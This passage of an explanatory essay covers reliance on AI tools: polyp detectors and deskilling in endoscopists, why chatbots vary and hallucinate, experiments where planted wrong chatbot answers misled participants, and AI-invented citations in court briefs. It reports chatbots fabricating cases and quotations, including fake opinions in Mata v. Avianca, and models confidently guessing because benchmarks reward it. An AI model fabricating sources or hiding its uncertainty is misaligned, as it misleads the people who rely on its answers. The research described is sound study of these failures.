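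It is also unclear how much the extra detection helps patients, since many of the additional adenomas are tiny. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) points out that no randomized trial has yet shown that detectors reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it.

### New patients, clinics and equipment

The main objection to relying on a record is that it covers only the conditions in which people tested the system. A network may do badly on images unlike those in its training set. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that precancerous changes in patients with inflammatory bowel disease may look different from the examples used to train GI Genius. A new camera can change the colours and sharpness of the image, and a software update can change the network's weights, so the old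 record describes a different network.

Several trials found little or no benefit in particular groups and settings. When experts examined people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer, a detector did not significantly improve adenoma detection (GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*). The German trial *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026) found no benefit for highly experienced endoscopists. In a trial of 1,399 people reported in *Late-breaking trials in IBD*, adenoma detection was 54.7% with a detector and 53.9% without, though the detector helped doctors find more serrated lesions, another type of polyp that can become cancerous.

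The doctors may already have been finding most of what the software marked, so these results don't necessarily mean that the detectors missed more polyps than usual. But the American endoscopists also had high detection rates and still improved, so nobody can yet reliably predict where a detector will help.

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that users of such systems can't simply assume the results are correct, because errors may have serious moral and legal consequences. But an endoscopist working alone can't do much to test a detector. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a detection rate of 30% from one of 35% requires about 1,400 colonoscopies with the detector and another 1,400 without it, which would take more than five years at ten a week. Individual doctors therefore have to rely on hospitals, manufacturers and regulators to keep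 testing.

The trials measure a doctor and a detector working together, so their results may also stop applying if the doctor changes, which using the detector might cause.

### Detection with the detector switched off

Four Polish clinics introduced the polyp detector ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the detector in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The study left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the detector. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

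Before the detector arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

With the detector on, the rate was 25.3%, about three points higher than without it in the same later months, but no higher than the endoscopists' rate before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of detectors, because the doctors in the comparison group had become less effective without them. This can't easily explain the American result, since detection there rose above its earlier level while detection at facilities without the device stayed roughly the same.

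The Polish result surprised Romańczyk, who told Fortune that overreliance might be part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). Endoscopists who expect a box to appear may search less actively. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had a detector.

### Other explanations for the fall

Comparing the same clinics before and after a change can't show that the change caused the difference, because other things, such as patients' ages, may have changed too. In this study, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 60% to 50%, the overall rate would fall from 27.3% to 25.2%, even if the doctors searched just as well.

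The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't fully adjust for differences that the clinics had not recorded. For example, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and there were no data on how long the doctors had spent looking.

The clinics also became much busier after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits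 instead.

Chance may also have contributed. The biggest drop was at the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and an unusually high rate often falls back towards the average. Comparing these clinics with similar ones that had no detector in the same months would have helped separate these explanations.

### A Norwegian trial in 2026

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had a detector, while they used one, GI Genius, and after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

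| | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

The detector helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had used it. For the experienced group, though, the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly five points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The trial also had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors may have improved with practice over the many months it lasted.

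The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the detector, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lasting loss of skill. In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without a detector did not decline, though practice over such a long period could have hidden a loss.

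*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The risk of deskilling is serious enough to test properly, but nobody has yet shown that detectors make experienced endoscopists lose their skill.

### Why skill loss would matter

In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at one task isn't always harmful. Endoscopists who spend less effort on spotting polyps might pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the colon or deciding what to remove. Van de Sande and colleagues describe this shift, if hospitals manage it properly, as part of building trust in AI, "much as with calculators and autopilot".

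Pupils who used calculators still had ordinary arithmetic lessons, so the comparison supports the condition about good management more than it supports giving up the skill.

A working detector could hide a decline in an endoscopist's skill. Suppose that a detector marks 90% of adenomas, an endoscopist working alone finds 80%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 2%. If the endoscopist's own rate falls to 60%, they miss 4%, a difference that a clinic could easily overlook. But if the detector then breaks down, the endoscopist will miss 40% of adenomas instead of 20%. In practice, some polyps are hard for both to see, so the combined miss rates would be higher.

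Skill loss also makes checking less worthwhile. On the formula e × d × L > c, a fall in the endoscopist's rate from 80% to 60% cuts the value of searching for the detector's misses by a quarter. If an unpractised doctor also has to search more slowly, c rises. Relying on the detector then becomes more reasonable, which leaves the doctor with even less practice. A less skilled endoscopist is also less likely to notice that the detector is missing polyps in a new group of patients or with a new camera.

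Trainees might never learn the skill. An editorial on the American study warned that detectors could become a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until someone takes it away, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the detector off, in simulations or routine work, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Doctors who practise on patients may miss some adenomas that the detector would have marked, so simulation is preferable where it is realistic enough. The records without the detector show how many adenomas doctors find unaided, which a clinic cannot know if it always leaves the detector on. Budzyń and colleagues could measure the fall in Poland only because the clinics switched the detector off on some days.

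## Chatbots that give wrong answers to reasoning questions

A clinic can measure a polyp detector's accuracy because the detector does only one job. A chatbot answers questions about tax, medicine, films and arithmetic, and may be almost always right on one subject and usually wrong on another. Its answer can also change when someone asks the same question twice. The uneven accuracy causes users more trouble than the changing answers, which critics of the calculator analogy often mention.

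### Why the same question can get different answers

A chatbot chooses each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly that choice favours the likely ones (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, their probabilities at 0.5 are about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

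A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes it reply the same way every time. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab showed this by sending one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different replies, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models.

The variation comes mainly from other people's requests. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long additions. The order of an addition matters because computers round as they go. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's user forum, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets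 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. The differences inside a model are normally tiny, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice.

Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that changing server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models vary in their output. Server traffic is in effect part of the input, although users can't see it, just as the Dalmellington bug depended on a leftover script that no screen showed. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical. Such fixes slow a system down by roughly a third, according to *GYROval*'s figures, and companies that host models do not generally guarantee repeatable output.

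Most of this variation occurs when a model gives competing options similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation significantly changed token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly changed those near 0 or 1. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, likewise describes the variation left at temperature 0 as limited to the few items where two options are almost equally likely. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%, users will get it almost every time.

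### Mistakes in unexpected places

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The right answer is 1, but it answered 2 or 3 each time, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. This is probably because a model may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

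People judge each other's abilities partly by assuming that someone who can do a hard task can do an easier one, so they would not expect a person who can write a competent essay to fail a simple reasoning question. That assumption does not hold for language models. Their ability to recall facts is uneven too. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

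Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may also get different answers because they phrased it differently. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature 0 the small model gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, and that outputs varied markedly more when the prompt changed.

A model's error rate is of little use without a description of the questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), whose experiment is described below, used questions that were chosen so that a chatbot would get them wrong. They were about small visual details in films, of a kind that people rarely write about online. Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiment, got nearly all of them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got them right, but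 all three failed on the hardest question, about what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. These results don't give an overall error rate for 2026 models, because the researchers picked the questions to cause errors, but they do show that recent models still give definite answers to questions they cannot answer correctly.

Many chatbots can now pass a sum to a calculator or write and run a short program, which makes their arithmetic as reliable as a calculator's. But the model still has to set up the calculation, and it can do that incorrectly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. Given that size, a calculator would have done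 every doubling correctly and still produced the wrong answer, as it does when a student sets up a drug dose calculation incorrectly.

### Why unpredictable errors matter more than random ones

Suppose one model has a random 10% chance of getting any question wrong. A user who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be wrong at most 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and will often be warned of an error because the answers disagree. Now suppose another model always gets the same 10% of questions wrong. Asking three times leaves the error rate at 10%, and the user gets no warning because the three answers match.

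Real models fall somewhere in between. The three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai would have made a user suspicious, but at temperature 0 the model might have repeated one wrong date every time. Temperature 0 makes a chatbot behave most like a calculator, so it can also remove evidence that the chatbot is guessing.

Predictable errors take much less work to catch. Suppose a model gets 10 out of 100 questions wrong, and its user knows that all the mistakes are among 20 questions about obscure people. The user can catch them all by checking those 20 answers. If the same 10 mistakes could be anywhere, the user has to check all 100. Users of a chatbot that can explain tax law but miscounts the letters in a word don't know which answers to check.

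Because a chatbot's answers are partly random, a user may be unable to reproduce a harmful one, and the company can say that it was a rare accident. Nicely, by contrast, could prove the Pentium bug to strangers with one division.

### Why models guess

Developers first train a model to imitate a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. A model that is bad at sorting will also write falsehoods, and they prove that

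rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − (number of valid responses / number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term is small too, and the sorting errors dominate.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

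A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and developers can encourage that in later training. But Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for that answer. On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to build a model that guesses.

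Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so the 30% guess would lose 6 points on average.

The mathematics shows that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the error in today's chatbots comes from such grading. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which decides how to train its own models, so badly designed tests are only a partial excuse. Another cause is that developers also train models on people's ratings, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

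Researchers disagree about how far developers can fix these errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of them on all inputs, alongside evidence that larger models contain usable signals of their own uncertainty. The two findings are compatible. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would not hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues note, but few people would find it a useful chatbot.

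### A chatbot with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when a chatbot is wrong. Their preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. They preregistered the experiments by recording their predictions before analysing the results.

Participants tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Anyone can check an answer in a few seconds by adding the two prices.

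Some participants had a chat window with OpenAI's model GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and a wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The wrong answer was always the tempting one, so the chatbot reinforced a mistake many people would have made on their own.

In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had one. Those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments, including puzzles on which they didn't consult the chatbot.

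| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, access to a chatbot that gave right answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and access to one that gave wrong answers lowered it by 14 (the abstract says 15). People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. They got no feedback, so most of them probably did not know that it had misled them.

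The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it, so the limit did not clearly make them more willing to accept wrong answers. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those without the limit solved 80% of the puzzles when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those with the limit solved 71% and 12%, so the gap was about 60 points in both groups.

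In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, but still accepted well over half. The rewarded group also did much better without the chatbot, so the harm from wrong advice did not shrink. By the figures in the table, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the others. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also combined the rewards with the feedback, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

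### What the 80% figure means

The 80% covers only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. Across all the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong, people accepted its answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). Many would have been wrong anyway, since those without a chatbot missed 54% of the puzzles. If the people who consulted it would have done about as well on their own, roughly two thirds of the wrong answers they accepted replaced mistakes they would have made without it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm.

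Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands one defined step to a tool such as a calculator but still directs the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students retained less from maths problems when they used generative AI, and it uses this contrast to explain why calculators had not caused a similar decline. The contrast also fits Voinea and colleagues' point that a calculator takes over only the middle stage of a task.

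But Shaw and Nave did not observe anyone's reasoning. They counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender and every correct rejection as offloading. Someone who thought hard about the bat and ball, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would be counted as surrendering. People who said they trusted AI more accepted more wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test accepted fewer. This suggests a lack of scrutiny explains part of the result, though perhaps not all.

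The share of wrong answers that people rejected (20%) and the share of cases in which the altered calculator aroused suspicion in LaCour and colleagues' first study (14%) measure different things. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they retyped a problem, even if they then accepted the wrong answer, while Shaw and Nave looked only at the final answer. A person who doubted the chatbot, reworked the puzzle and made the usual mistake would count as following it. The chatbot's errors also always matched a common intuition, unlike the calculator's. The students could have done much of the arithmetic themselves, but most people without a chatbot failed the average puzzle.

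The experiments therefore can't show whether people trust chatbots more than calculators. They do show that people accept most wrong answers from either tool when they have no warning that it is unreliable. This habit does more harm the more often the tool is wrong.

### Whether people learn to distrust a bad chatbot

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. In its four experiments, people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first experiment, the adviser was a chatbot that argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions. The fifth discussion measured how much people still relied on it.

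When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the chatbot's record made no significant difference. People generally trusted the chatbot from the start and lost trust only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. In another of the experiments, they relied on a chatbot more than on a human adviser (83% versus 65%).

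Feedback appears to have had a larger effect here than in Shaw and Nave's third study. The tasks and measures differ, but this is possibly because people can easily learn to distrust a chatbot that is always wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on a random half of the puzzles, so its past mistakes didn't help participants judge which later answers to reject. Outside the laboratory, chatbots are right much more often than in these studies, and users usually don't get quick feedback on factual questions.

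Another weakness of the reasoning puzzles is that they suggest a tempting wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues' questions about films avoid this, because most people have no such answer in mind about the colour of a team's uniform. The 3,132 participants in their five experiments could also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could ask for its advice. In a later one, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

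Asking an AI about a film one barely remembers is reasonable, and these participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. With 10 cents to win or lose on each question, some participants took more care. People asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%. At that rate, they would still have done better on average by declining to answer. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and people without money at stake almost never declined to answer.

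### What makes people doubt an answer

Kim and colleagues studied which features of an answer make people check it. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT in 2024. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of them the participant submitted the same wrong answer. The researchers then asked participants to try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking the chatbot to explain why it might be wrong. Participants got the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, so asking a chatbot to check itself is a weak way to catch errors.

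In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Most people in a pilot test had got these questions wrong. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
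|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. A language model can write a fluent argument for a false answer as easily as for a true one, so an explanation is little evidence that the answer is right. Sources were more useful, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

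People were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant these contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

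Sources help most if people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. They also spent about twice as long on each question. Some of this gap may reflect the kind of person who opens links. All the sources were real and relevant, unlike some that chatbots give. Links also made people more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong, even though most hadn't opened any.

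## Invented citations in court filings

The people who ignored the source links in the last experiment lost nothing by doing so. Lawyers can lose a fee, a client or their reputation for filing a brief with a false citation, yet they keep filing them, even though looking up a case usually takes about a minute.

American courts generally follow earlier decisions, so a brief (a lawyer's written argument) has to cite them. The citation "715 F.3d 975" refers to page 975 of volume 715 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. A language model can write a citation in this format for a case that never existed, for much the same reasons that it makes up a person's birthday.

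The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm 5,000 dollars. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, describes the case in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

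### A brief drafted with a legal research tool

In 2025 John Farris appealed against a sentence increase that a Kentucky trial court had imposed because he had played a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. *United States v. Farris* (2026), the opinion of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how Howe prepared the appeal.

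Howe had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, and CoCounsel wrote a first draft of the brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They looked up the citations and found three quotations that did not appear in the sources. The brief attributed one to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and the other two to the court's own decisions in *Washington* and *Anthony*.

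All three sources were real, but the brief also misdescribed both decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court had set an increase aside, but because of a counting rule that had no bearing on Farris's case. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had supervised anyone, although he had admitted doing so.

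Howe accepted that the AI had produced these errors and that he had not properly checked the draft. The court ruled that he should not have left staff to supervise the tool's output, and that lawyers must check such output even when it comes from a trusted supplier. English courts had presumed that Horizon was working properly, but the Sixth Circuit held the user responsible for the software's errors.

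The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Howe spent six hours on the draft, but he seems to have improved the text without comparing it with the cases.

### Three checks

The easiest check is whether the case exists. The non-profit Free Law Project has a free tool for this, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The project's software for developers can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. The user also has to compare the names, because an invented case can carry the volume and page number of a real one. A case missing from the database may still be real. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that 132 genuine citations in their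 test material returned no result there.

Checking a quotation takes a little longer because the lawyer has to open the opinion and search for the words. This is easy if the full text is available, but confirming the page number can require a paid subscription.

Checking whether a case supports the proposition takes the most work, because someone has to read the opinion and understand both what the court decided and what the brief is trying to prove. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database on 19 October 2026 involved a real authority that did not support the point. Judge Elrod wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstated law from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

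Software can do some of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, with a different set of tools, found 63%, and 76% of its warnings were correct. Half of the excerpts contained planted errors. Ordinary briefs presumably contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. The software also found more than ten genuine mistakes that human authors had made before chatbots were available.

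### What a link to a legal database removes

Many legal AI products search a database for relevant opinions, then pass the text to a language model, which writes the answer. This largely ensures that the cited cases exist, but not that the model quotes or describes them accurately. In Howe's brief, for example, all three sources existed, but all three quotations were false.

In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues found that commercial tools of this kind hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, according to both Demir and the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Suppliers had marketed some of the tools as free of hallucinations. An earlier study had found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, so the database probably helps a good deal. The products have since changed and may now do better. But in October 2026 a federal court was still dealing with filings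 whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

The third check remains necessary partly because models tend to pick some authority even when none fits. Demir gave models short passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (rulings on a point of law) each passage cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

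Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six models, chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of a large sample of all the questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a different type of model agreed, that rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model helped because it often failed on different questions, just as an older processor exposed the Pentium's faulty division.

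### Detected cases and error rates

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

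The total of 2,334 cases can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI. The rate would be about one in 430 if there have been a million such filings, or about one in 4,300 if there have been ten million.

The number of bad filings is unknown too. With a few exceptions, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that many false citations probably go unnoticed and that judges don't mention all the ones they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. A fall in the count could therefore mean fewer errors, less attention from judges, or errors that are harder to spot.

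Liu and colleagues measured an error rate by giving 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checking more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or had the wrong name. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. These rates are compatible with Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026, since newer models and search tools may have improved on GPT-5.1.

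Even a low rate adds up over a whole brief. If each citation has a chance p of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that a filing with 40 citations contains at least one false citation is

1 − (1 − p)^40.

| Chance that a citation is false | Chance of at least one in 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o release) | 39% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 93% |

In practice, false citations may cluster, for example in briefs on obscure points of law. They would then appear in fewer filings, with more in each.

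### Why lawyers skip the checks

Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Checking citations is often hard for people without a lawyer, because they usually have no subscription to a commercial database and many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. In Canada, where a free public database covers every court, a tribunal said that checking took only "a simple search".

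Lawyers have fewer excuses, but they are less certain to be penalized than it seems. Suppose that 1% of citations are fake, that a fake citation costs a lawyer 5,000 dollars if the court notices, and that looking up a case takes 5 dollars' worth of time. If courts notice every fake, each lookup avoids an average of 50 dollars in penalties. If they notice one in twenty, it avoids only 2.50 dollars, less than the lookup costs. These invented figures show how a lawyer who considers only the risk of punishment might skip even a cheap check. The calculation leaves out the harm to clients like Farris and to the courts.

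Experience can also make lawyers careless, because a tool that sometimes invents cases can still get many briefs right in a row. A legal commentator writes in LLRX's *The fallacy of the calculator* that people are less inclined to check an AI tool the more often it gives them correct results. He had compared this with never double-checking a calculator, but later withdrew the comparison.

An Australian researcher, Alimardani, describes a similar process he calls "verification drift", in which people know that AI makes mistakes but come to rely on it anyway. His study, *Borderline disaster*, looked at how law students at the University of Wollongong used generative AI in an assignment. Although the students had been told why verification matters and given feedback on their attempts to use the tools, "a notable portion" of them submitted fabricated or inaccurate material. Alimardani attributes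 part of the problem to verification drift, according to the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*.

He appears to have proposed this explanation without measuring it. False material in a finished assignment doesn't show whether a student gradually checked less, never checked at all, or checked and missed the error. Measuring a gradual decline in checking would require a record of how often the same people opened their sources over weeks or months.

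In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, Alimardani also blames the work that checking takes. He overlooked several plausible errors while marking, and found them only when he later spent several hours on each assignment. If an expert who is looking for errors can miss them, some lawyers who file false statements of law may have done some checking.

Other lawyers rely on a chatbot to check or correct their citations. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 in May 2026 over seven false or misrepresented quotations. A law clerk had caught invented quotations in the first draft, but the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The lawyers in *Mata* had likewise asked ChatGPT for copies of the cases it had invented.

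### Whether checking cancels the time saved

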